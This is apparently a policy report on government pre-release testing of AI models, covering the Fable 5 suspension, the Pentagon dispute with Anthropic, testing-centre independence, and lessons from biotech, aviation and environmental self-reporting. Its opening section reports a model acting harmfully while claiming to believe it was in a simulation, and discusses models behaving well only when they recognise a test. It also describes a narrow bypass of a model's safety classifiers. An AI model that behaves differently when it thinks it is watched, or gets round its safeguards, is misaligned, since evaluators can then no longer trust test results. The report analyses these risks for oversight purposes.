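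In Anthropic's four break-ins, the models had a good reason to think that nothing was real, because the company had told them they were in a simulation with no internet access. But Mythos 5 had bad reasons for believing this in the British tests, which makes its belief look more like an excuse.

Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise testers to treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This seems right, because a model that wrongly concludes that a real person is imaginary could make the same mistake outside a test. But good behaviour in a test may not carry over outside it. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), UK AISI and Anthropic disagree about why newer models behaved better in the same kind of test. The models may have improved through training, or they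 may have realised that they were being tested. The government tester did not settle the question, but it did provide an alternative to the company's explanation.

### What a clean result can show

Even if a model doesn't recognize that it is being tested, a test that finds no failures only puts an upper limit on the danger. If testers make *n* independent attempts to defeat a safeguard and none succeeds, they can be 95% confident that the success rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*. After 300 unsuccessful attempts, the limit is 1%. If the true rate were 0.1%, someone who made 1,000 attempts would still have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attackers also learn from their failures and may be more skilled than the testers.

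A clean result is even weaker evidence of safety if models can recognise the test. Suppose that 10% of models like the one under test have a dangerous tendency, that the test exposes the tendency 90% of the time if the model does not recognise the test, and that safe models always pass. If dangerous models never recognise the test, a clean result reduces the chance that this model is dangerous from 10% to about 1%. If they recognise it 80% of the time and behave well when they do, the test exposes only 18% of them, and a clean result reduces the chance only to about 8%, although the test report could look identical.

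Testers can reduce this problem by making tests more realistic, studying records of ordinary use, and looking inside the model for signs that it has recognised the test. But using the real internet helped make the British tests dangerous, usage records can contain customers' secrets, and the probes that Goyal and colleagues trained on one kind of lie often failed on another.

A test that finds a dangerous ability is much easier to interpret than one that finds nothing. If a model completes a 32-step attack even once, it has the ability to do so. Failure may mean that the model lacks the ability, that the testers lacked time or skill, or that the model held back. An agency that announces a clean result should therefore say which version it tested, what access it had, how many days and attempts the testing took, and how it checked whether the model had detected that it was being tested.

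## How governments have used their access and their power

Before Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, American and British government testers attacked its safeguards and found no general way past them. Three days after the release, the US government issued an order that led Anthropic to withdraw the model from all customers worldwide. The officials who test a model are often not the ones who can restrict it, so a lab that cooperates with the testers still has to deal with the officials who can.

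### The withdrawal of Fable 5

Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to selected partners for defensive security work. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model, and all but the most skilled people, at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic relied on Fable 5's safeguards to keep the public from using those skills. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and the company's own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards before launch. None found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of blocked abilities.

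Researchers at Amazon, which sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud service, found a narrower way around the safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Amazon took its concerns to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, although he does not directly oversee AI testing.

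Late on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it. CAISI, which had a testing agreement with Anthropic, is part of the same department. The directive barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using either model inside or outside the United States. Because the directive took effect immediately and Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities in real time, the company shut off both models for everyone.

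Officials may have tried persuasion before issuing the directive. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Dario Amodei had resisted requests to take Fable 5 off the market voluntarily. If those requests came first, the order was less sudden than it appears in Anthropic's account.

### Why officials acted and why Anthropic objected

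The administration said little in public about its evidence. Bove reports that it feared hostile users could get past the guardrails and misuse the models. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* adds that officials, allied governments and leading AI companies were increasingly worried that such models could automate sophisticated cyberattacks or speed up the development of biological weapons. A senior official told Axios that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was "fixing a problem".

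The government had a stronger case than it made in public, based on facts that Anthropic accepts. Only safeguards kept the public from using Mythos 5's hacking skills, and Anthropic had said at launch that perfect safeguards were probably impossible. Outsiders had found a gap by the third day, and officials could not know that Friday whether someone would widen it over the weekend. Anthropic could switch the model back on later, but nobody could undo the damage if attackers broke into hospitals or power companies.

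Anthropic replied that the bypass exposed nothing dangerous. It said the flaws in the demonstration it reviewed were minor and already known, and that less capable models could find them too. The company later tested eight other models, including its own much smaller Haiku 4.5, and all of them could write the same exploit demonstration. It had also set Fable 5's classifiers to block a good deal of harmless security work as a safety margin, and it judged that the bypass unlocked only work within that margin. The company argued that if governments recalled models over findings like this, every developer would have to stop releasing models.

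Anthropic judged the bypass by what it had produced so far, while officials had to guess what else it might produce. Anthropic's tests are good evidence on the narrower question of what it had produced, though the company ran them itself. The officials' worry was reasonable for a few days and became less so as time passed and nobody extended the bypass. A concern like that would justify a short suspension and a fast technical review.

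The bypass does less to justify a ban based on nationality. An American criminal could have used it too, and foreign customers regained access to Fable 5 in July along with everyone else. Axios found it unclear what Anthropic had changed to address the department's concern about foreign users. Export control was probably the quickest legal tool available, but it did not fit the problem. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the directive an escalation and advises developers to consider whether they need controls to check users' nationality. A lab with such controls might be able to keep serving its American customers during a similar order.

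### How the suspension ended

On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, after being unavailable for about 18 days. Anthropic had meanwhile worked with the government to train a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also interrupts harmless coding and debugging more often.

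Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI has not published its own assessment, so the public knows its researchers' opinion only through Anthropic. If CAISI already held that opinion of the old safeguards on 12 June, its parent department either did not ask for it or based its decision on other grounds.

Cooperating with testers before the release did not protect Anthropic from the order. It may have shortened the suspension, because CAISI's staff already knew the safeguards and could compare the new version with the old one. But no lab that had refused testing has been through a similar suspension, so nobody can say how long this one would have lasted without that cooperation. Amazon's help and pressure from customers may have mattered as much. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points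 out that nobody in the federal government or at the labs is legally required to listen to CAISI, although many people think it has some of the best technical staff in Washington.

On the day the government lifted the controls, Anthropic made four commitments to it:

- It will give government partners earlier access to models that materially advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with Anthropic engineers working alongside the testers.
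- It will quickly tell officials about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, share the safeguards it builds in response, and send them its threat reports before publication.
- It will set up teams to work on the government's research priorities and provide computing power for government testing.
- It will work with the government and other companies on a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

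Anthropic says these commitments partly reflect what it was already doing, after nearly two years of testing with US agencies. Neither side has called them a condition for lifting the controls. Still, a company is in a weak bargaining position when officials are keeping its best product off the market. Bove notes that the risk of the government turning off Anthropic's models at will could also hinder the company's planned share sale. Anthropic's offer of computing power will make government testers more dependent on a company they test.

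Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It would score a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs, and how easily others could discover it. Amazon's finding would score low on the first measure if Anthropic's tests are right. Officials might have scored it higher, but on 12 June they and Anthropic had no shared scale for judging severity. The plan's weakness is that developers are writing the standard that governments may use to decide when to act against them.

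### GPT-5.6 and release by request

While Fable 5 was still offline, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small set of approved customers. It did so after a request from the US government, Axios reports. The Sol version later became publicly available.

OpenAI's customers avoided the disruption that Anthropic's suffered because they had not yet built anything on the new model. But an informal request can be harder to contest than an order. Anthropic could in principle have challenged the directive in court, while OpenAI had no order to challenge because it had chosen to comply with a request. The public also learns less from a request, because officials don't have to cite a legal power or give a reason.

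After lifting the controls on Fable 5, Lutnick wrote that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model. No law required his approval for a release. Two restrictions in one month, and a Cabinet member's talk of approval, support Dean Ball's charge that de facto licensing had begun. But officials imposed both restrictions in the weeks before they had finished their review framework, so the restrictions could reflect improvisation more than a settled policy. Axios described the system at the time as "ad hoc".

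### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The government's harshest treatment of a lab in 2026 grew out of a contract, not testing. In January, Pete Hegseth, head of the Department of Defense (now also called the Department of War), ordered that its AI contracts allow any lawful use. Anthropic had dropped most of its restrictions for military customers but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

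On 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, which allows the department to exclude a supplier over dangers such as spying or sabotage. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply its models without the restrictions. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, later observed that using the Act would have meant treating Anthropic as essential to national security.

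Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. Formal designations followed in early March.

A favourable government review gave Anthropic no lasting protection here either. The department's security agency had granted the company a Top Secret facility clearance after an 18-month review, while both restrictions were in force. In July 2025, the department had signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million.

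The Pentagon argued that it could not rely on a supplier that might interfere with a model during military use. Its lawyers cited a 2025 episode in which a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Thayer (2026), who filed a court brief supporting the Pentagon, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a critical supplier creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses. Commanders have good reason to want a tool that its maker cannot withdraw during an operation, and a customer that dislikes the terms is entitled to buy elsewhere.

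The California court found that Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the two restrictions, which existed only in the contract. The government dropped its claim that the company had backdoor access and conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models whose workings outsiders cannot inspect. Its remaining argument was that officials did not trust Anthropic, largely because of the company's public criticism. On 27 August, the court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, had denied it a hearing beforehand, and had acted arbitrarily.

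Less than a month later, on 25 September, a federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, reached a different result and upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude by two votes to one. The majority found that the department had "ample support" for seeing a security risk in continuing to use Claude in its systems, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). It also held that balancing the risks of new technology was Hegseth's responsibility, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

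The courts disagreed about how good the Pentagon's reasons were, but they were applying different laws. The appeals court considered an exclusion under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, while the California court considered the wider boycott and a designation under a separate defence statute. Together, the rulings appear to mean that the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems, including those that contractors run, but cannot forbid contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

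On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse still listed as ongoing in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree. The court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are few to base a forecast on.

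### What a refusal can cost

Anthropic refused a customer's terms of use, which is different from refusing an audit. There is no public evidence that the US government has punished a lab for declining a safety test. A lab should still expect officials to remember a refusal and to have several powers they could use in response. The Pentagon case gives some indication of how much the courts would help.

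Help from the courts is slow. Anthropic filed its appeal on 9 March and got a decision 200 days later, even though the court had agreed to speed up the case. In April, the court refused to suspend the exclusion during the appeal, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with the Pentagon's choice of AI during a war. Anthropic had put its possible losses at hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, and a smaller lab might not survive long enough to win.

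The appeals court's ruling could also affect other companies. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) warns that the ruling widens what can count as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain. CCIA, a technology trade association, had filed a brief supporting Anthropic. A lab that sells nothing to the military has less to fear from this label, but it can still be subject to export controls.

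The California ruling is more encouraging for labs that want to explain a refusal publicly. If it stands, officials can decline to buy from a lab that criticizes them but cannot impose sweeping penalties because of the criticism. The court also noted that while the Pentagon was calling Anthropic a threat, other federal officials were discussing work with the company on Mythos in sensitive settings. Good relations with one office are therefore weak evidence of how another will behave.

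### A framework written for a few companies

Officials finished the review framework in August 2026, and it was meant to make the government's conduct more predictable. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August, officials showed the final version to selected companies but did not let them scan or photograph it. Participants were therefore relying largely on memory, according to a September *Scoop* from Axios (2026). The framework also had no process for reporting incidents to the public, which was a noticeable gap after the Hugging Face break-in.

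Axios' *Scoop* (2026), an August report on the document's contents, found no clear definition of a "state-of-the-art" model or a "national security risk". A model has to be both to qualify, so even a lab that read the document might not have known whether its model did. Officials from several offices conduct the review, so a lab may not know whose opinion counts. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reports that nobody outside the process knew whether any foreign government could become a trusted partner with early access.

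Smaller labs and those that release open-weight models also have a commercial complaint. Nolan reports that they worry customers will come to prefer closed models that the government appears to have approved. Some companies that work with open weights did not know whether they could submit a model at all. Exclusion could also help them by sparing them the delay and expense of a review. Which effect is larger depends on whether buyers treat a review as a seal of approval, and nobody has yet published evidence that they do. The complaint about secrecy is stronger, because a company cannot prepare for rules that only its larger competitors have seen.

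Twenty-eight organisations asked Trump on 9 September to publish the framework (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). The signatories included the Center for American Progress on the left and Americans for Prosperity on the right. They accepted that the government might have to withhold some portions, but they wanted to see the review's standards, requirements and structure, because officials with early access to a model may also be able to keep it from the public. They added that Congress needs to read the framework while it writes laws on the same subject.

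### The case for secrecy

Officials have good reasons to keep parts of the process secret. If they published the benchmark for hacking skills, a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold. Foreign intelligence services could learn which abilities worry the United States most, and might infer which American systems are weak. Attackers could use a detailed report on a model to decide which of its skills are worth unlocking. Labs may also share more information if they trust officials to keep it private.

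These reasons apply to the benchmark and the threshold, which the executive order classifies, but much less to the framework, which is unclassified. An attacker gains nothing from learning how long a review lasts, who may see the model's weights, or how a lab can dispute a finding. When Axios asked about publication, a White House official said only that officials were not going to "broadcast" something to everyone just because it was unclassified, not that the document was dangerous.

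Rules known to staff at a dozen firms are also hard to keep secret. A capable foreign intelligence service has a fair chance of learning them, while American researchers and small labs do not. Officials could publish the framework and put the sensitive numbers in a classified annex, which is close to what the coalition requested.

### How independent is the testing centre?

Until June 2026, CAISI published reports on some of the models it tested. In the week of Fable 5's release, Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relayed a Wall Street Journal report that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told the centre to pause publication while the government carried out the new executive order. The order reportedly came amid concern that people could misuse advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons.

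CNN reported a broader restriction, under which CAISI's staff had to stop communicating with the public and could not attend meetings with other agencies. Gizmodo, however, expected the centre to keep working with those agencies. If CNN is right and the restriction still applied on 12 June, the people who knew Fable 5's safeguards best may have had trouble telling the rest of the government about them.

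This stemmed from a dispute over who should test models. CNN's sources said some officials wanted to route the work through the NSA. Others replied that only CAISI had the right staff, and that the NSA's rules for handling sensitive information would hinder the work. CAISI had about 30 people at the time.

The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. In April, the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, but replaced him with Chris Fall while Burns was still going through the hiring process, according to *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026). Fall resigned after a few months. Since then, the head of NIST has run the centre alongside his main job, ABC News reports. A lab that has spent months teaching testers about its systems loses some of the benefit of that work whenever the leadership changes.

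In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials from the centre would move to the White House and report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office. A White House official said the reason was coordination problems. Similarly, the Associated Press reported in November, citing two former government officials, that the centre's staff were answering informally to a White House office.

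Critics told the AP that political appointees might soften the centre's findings to suit the technology industry. No one has produced evidence that appointees have changed a finding, but with publication halted, outsiders would have little chance of noticing if they did. Others expect the move to bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money, which it needs. A tester that the president's advisers listen to could also do more good than an independent one they ignore, as the Fable 5 case suggests.

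The bigger difficulty is that Cairncross's office now has roles that can conflict. It helps decide how the government reviews models, it has influence over the testers, and in September it asked labs not to give Britain's institute new models until American officials had examined them. If a test result made the office's policy look bad, the office would have a reason not to publish it.

### Which protections would answer which fear

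Labs and the public have different fears about government access, and no single reform answers them all.

| Fear | Protection | What it would leave unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Officials halt a model without giving detailed reasons | A statute that sets out who may suspend a model, on what evidence and for how long | Officials could use another power, such as export controls, unless the statute ruled that out |
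| Labs need informal approval, and insiders know more than others | Published criteria and deadlines, with a classified annex for benchmarks | Officials could still apply the criteria unfairly |
| A decision is wrong or vindictive | An appeal within days to judges with security clearances | Judges often defer to the executive on national security |
| Officials use test results, or a refusal to be tested, in a contract dispute | Separation of testing from procurement | The government needs to know about serious flaws in products it buys |
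| Officials bury or soften a finding | A legal duty to publish summaries, and a director with a fixed term | A president could still leave the post empty or cut the budget |

A statute might not have brought Fable 5 back sooner. The FRONTIER Act would allow a provisional suspension of up to 45 days, more than twice as long as the actual one. But Anthropic would have had a defined legal standard and a hearing before any longer suspension. Officials would still need the power to act within hours, in case a jailbreak was as dangerous as they feared on 12 June. A law could allow that and require them to give the lab written evidence within, for example, two days.

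Speed matters even more for appeals. A court that takes 200 days cannot help a lab with an 18-day suspension, and the lab could lose most of a model's early sales before a judge read the first brief. A small panel with technical advisers could decide such cases faster. The jailbreak scale that Anthropic and its partners are drafting might be useful to the panel if the government and independent researchers helped write it.

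Separating testing from procurement would require changing the present arrangements. Executive Order 14409 lets the director of the NSA decide which models are covered, and the NSA is part of the Pentagon. Anthropic is therefore expected to submit its most capable models voluntarily to an agency within the department that has excluded the company as a security risk. A rule could bar the testers from telling contracting officers whether a lab took part or how its model performed, except to report flaws in systems the government already uses.

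A lab can now ask CAISI to agree in writing to keep test results away from contracting officers, meet a deadline, and let the lab publish a summary that both sides have checked. But CAISI cannot bind the Pentagon or the White House, and its agreement with Anthropic did not restrain the export control officials in its own department. Only Congress could make such promises binding across the government.

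## Industries where early cooperation with government lasted

An AI lab that lets government testers in today relies on promises that other officials can ignore. Companies in other industries have cooperated on assurances almost as weak, and some of those arrangements have lasted for decades. Early genetic engineers and developers of genetically modified crops showed officials a new technology before anyone had proved it harmful, much as AI labs do in pre-deployment testing. Airlines and factories report their own past violations, which is closer to reporting an AI safety incident.

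### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to splice DNA from one organism into another, usually a bacterium, and called the result recombinant DNA. Some of them worried that a modified gut bacterium could escape and spread disease, and in 1974 they called for a pause in the riskiest experiments. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of American medical research, issued safety guidelines on 23 June 1976. The guidelines sorted experiments by possible danger, set a level of containment for each class, and ruled out a few experiments.

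NIH could enforce its recombinant DNA guidelines only through its grants. In 1980 Martin Cline, a researcher at the University of California, tried gene therapy on two patients abroad without approval, and NIH took away some of his funding. It could not penalize a company that had no grants. Officials conceded in *Questions and Answers regarding the Accelerated Processing of Recombinant DNA Inventions* that no existing law let the government make private institutions comply. They proposed instead that the Patent Office process a company's applications faster if the company certified that it followed the guidelines, at least in part.

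Companies also had reason to expect a law. In March 1977 a federal committee recommended one that would cover private laboratories, and members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills over the next two years. In 1977 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, made the guidelines compulsory for every laboratory within its limits.

Companies worried about a federal law partly because it might expose their confidential information. Whale (1977), in *Memorandum on Disclosure of Confidential Information Under Recombinant DNA Statute*, argued that early disclosure would almost eliminate the chance of a patent. Most countries refuse to patent an invention that is already public, so a company could lose its patent rights abroad if an open government file described its project. Whale also warned against relying on the trade-secret exemption in the Freedom of Information Act, which allows an agency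 to withhold secrets but does not require it to.

Congress passed none of the bills. Many scientists lobbied against them, and new research made the worst dangers look unlikely. In 1980 NIH added rules for voluntary compliance that addressed the companies' main fear, that their secrets would be disclosed. A company registered a biosafety committee with NIH and submitted the projects that would have needed approval if NIH had funded them. It could mark the parts it considered secret and ask, before submitting a document, whether NIH could protect it. If someone later requested the marked material, NIH would consult the company and warn it before releasing anything. The agency's advisory committee discussed companies' secrets in closed session, and federal employees who leaked them risked prosecution.

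When Genentech and Eli Lilly wanted to grow bacteria that made human insulin in volumes above the ten-litre limit in NIH's guidelines, they told NIH about the organism, the inserted gene and the containment equipment. Both companies would need approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell the insulin, so they had little to gain by quarrelling with another health agency. The leading firms appear to have cooperated, but nobody could count the private projects that were never reported to NIH.

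Cooperation became less burdensome as the evidence improved. The Congressional Research Service (1982) recorded that NIH had republished the guidelines in full three times since 1978. The January 1980 version lowered the containment requirements for many experiments with a weakened bacterial strain used in about 80% of all studies. NIH had also tried to win public trust by adding 14 members to the advisory committee in December 1978, six of them not biologists, and by having the committee debate proposed changes in public.

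The 1994 edition of the guidelines (Federal Register, 1994) still had a section on voluntary compliance. By then other agencies, including the FDA, regulated most of the products. Confidentiality was still in dispute more than twenty years after the guidelines began, when BIO, the biotechnology industry's trade association, argued that a proposed revision was unlawful because it would make trade secrets public.

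The Cambridge ordinance is evidence against the view that the voluntary scheme saved the industry from a harmful law. Biogen opened laboratories in the city a few years after the ordinance made the guidelines compulsory there, and Cambridge grew into one of the world's largest centres of biotechnology. A federal commission might have been slower and stricter than a city board, but a young company could evidently operate under a legal duty to follow the guidelines.

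### Genetically modified crops

The FDA set out its approach to genetically modified food in its *Statement of Policy* (May 1992), which treats food from a new plant variety much like any other food. The developer is responsible for its safety and needs approval in advance only if the plant contains something that counts as a food additive, such as a new protein that experts do not generally recognise as safe. The agency invites developers to consult it before they sell the food.

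A developer gives the FDA a summary of its safety work, covering the added gene and its source, the proteins the plant now makes, any resemblance to known toxins or allergens, and how the plant's nutrients compare with those of ordinary varieties. *New Plant Variety Background* explains that the agency evaluates the data and replies by letter. The FDA considers a consultation complete only once it has resolved all safety and regulatory issues. It works mainly from the developer's own studies, whereas the AI testers CAISI and UK AISI run their own tests.

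Developers do not have to consult the FDA, but if a food proves unsafe or contains an unapproved additive, the agency can ask a court to seize it or stop its sale. A developer that skips the consultation therefore risks losing its product if it has misread the law.

According to the FDA's *Programs on Food from New Plant Varieties*, the agency completed its first consultation in 1994, and developers of genetically engineered plants "routinely participate" before bringing food to market. Daily Intake's *FDA Encourages Participation in Voluntary Plant Biotechnology Consultation Program* (2019) reported a total of 184 consultations. FDA officials said no food safety concerns had emerged after any of them.

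That record is reassuring about sudden, serious harm, which someone would probably have noticed, but it is weaker evidence about small or slow effects. American shops sold these foods without labels for most of the period, so a doctor could hardly have linked a mild illness to one of them. The agency was also judging its own programme.

Crop developers have commercial reasons to consult the FDA. In 2000, testers found taco shells containing traces of StarLink, a maize that regulators had allowed only in animal feed because they worried it might cause allergies. Food companies recalled about 300 products, and some foreign buyers avoided American maize. A seed company sells to farmers, who sell to mills and exporters, and any of these can refuse a crop that might cause such a scare. Developing a modified crop takes years of laboratory work and field trials, and the FDA can read the file while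 other work continues, which limits the delay to sales. Most of the early crops also needed compulsory clearance from the Department of Agriculture, and those that made their own insecticide needed it from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA).

In January 2001 the FDA proposed a compulsory notice rule, under which developers would have had to inform the agency at least 120 days before selling a new bioengineered food. Officials expected later modifications to be more complex and wanted to be sure of hearing about all of them. The rule was aimed at any future company that did not consult the agency, and it would have changed little for companies that already did. The FDA never finalized the rule.

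No food scandal has yet shown that to be a mistake. Gene editing, which makes small, precise changes to a plant's own DNA, could strain the arrangement more because small firms, which have less reputation to protect, can afford it. So far the FDA has tried to encourage these firms to take part. Calyxt, a small company, had the first genome-edited plant to complete the process, a soybean edited to produce healthier oil. A guide for developers by the American Seed Trade Association (2025) covers both voluntary premarket meetings and full consultations.

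### Airlines that report themselves

In December 1974 a TWA airliner struck a ridge near Washington after its crew misread an approach instruction. A United crew had narrowly avoided the same accident there a few weeks earlier and had told their airline, but the warning never reached TWA. In response, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting scheme for the whole industry. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so the FAA soon arranged for NASA, which has no power over pilots, to collect the reports instead.

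Pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers have filed well over a million safety reports with NASA, which removes names before sharing what it learns. A pilot who reports an accidental violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or a suspension, although the protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

Airlines have a separate route, the Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program. An airline that finds it has broken a safety rule tells the FAA before the agency finds out, stops the violation at once, and fixes the underlying cause. In return, the FAA closes the case without a fine. These reports alert the FAA to faults it would otherwise miss, since it has far too few inspectors to check every aircraft. Since 1996, federal law has also let the agency keep voluntarily shared safety information from the public. Large airlines generally take part, knowing that the FAA can ground their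 aircraft or revoke their right to fly.

Southwest Airlines showed how an airline could abuse the programme. In 1988 part of the fuselage of an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 tore away in flight, killing one person. The FAA later ordered airlines to check older 737s for cracks every 4,500 flights. On 14 March 2007, Southwest found it had missed these checks on 46 aircraft, and the next day it told the FAA inspector who supervised its maintenance.

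FAA rules required Southwest to ground the planes. The inspector instead "permitted—and encouraged" a formal disclosure that would spare the airline any penalty, according to the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *OIG Statement on SWA*. Southwest filed the disclosure and said it was now complying, but the planes kept flying for eight days after the first notice, making 1,451 flights with about 145,000 passengers. When mechanics later inspected the planes, they found cracks in five.

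The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Review of FAA's Safety Oversight of Airlines* (2008) traced this to weaknesses in the disclosure programme as well as a lenient official. An inspector could both accept a disclosure and close it without a superior's review. Southwest's manager for disclosures had recently worked at the FAA under the inspector who handled them, and had joined the airline within two weeks of leaving. The programme was supposed to forgive a violation only if the airline fixed its cause, yet the FAA kept accepting Southwest's disclosures even though the airline had violated four safety directives eight times since December 2006.

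Ordinary inspections should have caught the problem, but the FAA had not reviewed Southwest's system for following such directives since 1999, and its inspectors had not completed 21 key inspections in at least five years. One FAA inspector had raised concerns as early as 2003. After he objected to how the disclosure was handled, someone filed an anonymous complaint against him, and the agency removed him from oversight duties for five months. FAA reviewers had found by April 2007 that the supervising inspector was complicit, but the agency did not begin enforcement until November. The case became a public scandal only after two inspectors took it to Congress.

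In March 2008 the FAA proposed fining Southwest Airlines a record $10.2 million for flying planes that had missed checks. Southwest called the checks "routine and redundant" and denied that safety had ever been at stake, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *FAA Hits Southwest Airlines with Record $10.2 Million Proposed Fine* (2008). The planes had made nearly 60,000 flights while out of compliance, so the proposed fine came to about $170 a flight. The airline settled for $7.5 million in 2009.

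The Inspector General made eight recommendations. The FAA agreed to have a second official review disclosures, to check that airlines had fixed the causes, and to bar its former inspectors from handling an airline's dealings with the agency for two years. It refused to rotate supervising inspectors between airlines, and only partly accepted an independent office to investigate its own staff's safety concerns. Congress created such an office in 2012 and wrote the stricter review of disclosures into law. The programme survived because officials repaired it and the FAA had kept the power to punish airlines that misused it.

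American airlines went from February 2009 to January 2025 without a major fatal crash. Voluntary reporting probably contributed, along with better aircraft, training and navigation, though nobody can say how much. It did not prevent the crash that ended that run, when an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people. Investigators found that pilots had been reporting close calls with helicopters there for years, but the right agency had received the reports and not acted on them.

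### Factories that confess to pollution

In 1995 the EPA offered companies a similar bargain, the Audit Policy. A company that looks systematically for its own violations, reports them promptly, corrects them and prevents a repeat can have its penalty reduced or waived. The agency also says it generally will not recommend prosecution. The offer excludes repeated violations and those that caused serious harm. A company now has 21 days from discovery to file a report through the EPA's online system.

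Companies hesitate to look for problems partly because looking is expensive. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) cites Occidental Petroleum, which had to monitor 140,000 points in Texas for possible leaks, producing at least 4 million readings. The paper adds that a company may fear that finding a problem makes the regulator more likely to find it too.

Nearly 3,500 facilities disclosed violations to the EPA between 1997 and 2003, a small share of those that could have. In 2005, about 1,500 of the roughly 1.1 million facilities the EPA regulated did so. Pfaff and Sanchirico found that the disclosures were typically about minor matters. The policy's terms may partly explain this, because a company that has caused serious harm gets no relief and so has little reason to come forward. A safe harbour for AI labs would face the same difficulty. Covering serious failures may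 excuse conduct the public wants punished, but labs will mostly report trivial failures if serious ones are excluded.

Inspections should lead companies to confess violations by making them think they are more likely to be caught. As an invented example, suppose a company finds a violation that carries a $200,000 fine and puts the chance of getting caught at 5%. Silence costs $10,000 on average, so if confessing would cost $30,000 in lawyers' fees and hurried repairs, the company keeps quiet. If inspectors then visit, find something else, and leave the manager thinking the chance is 25%, silence costs $50,000 on average and confessing becomes cheaper.

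*Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) used comprehensive data on the Audit Policy and found that facilities were more likely to disclose violations if regulators had recently inspected them or taken enforcement action against them. Legal immunity for disclosed violations also encouraged disclosure. This evidence suggests that the programme relied heavily on ordinary enforcement to encourage disclosure.

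*Corporate self-policing and the environment* found no evidence that inspections increased disclosure, contrary to Short and Toffel's result. It compared all 551 companies that disclosed a violation over two years with 551 others that regulators had caught breaking environmental law. However, regulators probably caught many of the comparison companies by inspecting them. If both groups had been inspected often, the comparison could easily miss an effect. Short and Toffel's result is more convincing for that reason, but the disagreement makes any precise estimate of the effect unreliable. In both studies, large firms disclosed more often than small ones.

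*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2008) examined whether firms that report their own violations go on to behave better. Toffel and Short matched each facility that had disclosed with facilities that had not, but that were in the same industry and had identical numbers of inspections, violations and enforcement actions in each of the previous two years. They followed the resulting 19,986 facilities, 688 of which had disclosed, for up to five years.

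The study measured conduct by counting accidental releases of toxic chemicals, such as spills and burst tanks, at facilities required to report them. Regular self-checks should prevent some of these releases by catching a worn valve or an overfilled container. The study also counted Clean Air Act inspections to see whether officials treated disclosers differently.

| Facilities that disclosed, compared with matched ones that did not | Accidental releases | Inspections |
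|---|---|---|
| All | 20% fewer | 17% fewer |
| Clean record in the year of disclosure and the two before | 23% fewer | 23% fewer |
| At least one citation in that time | No clear change | No clear change |

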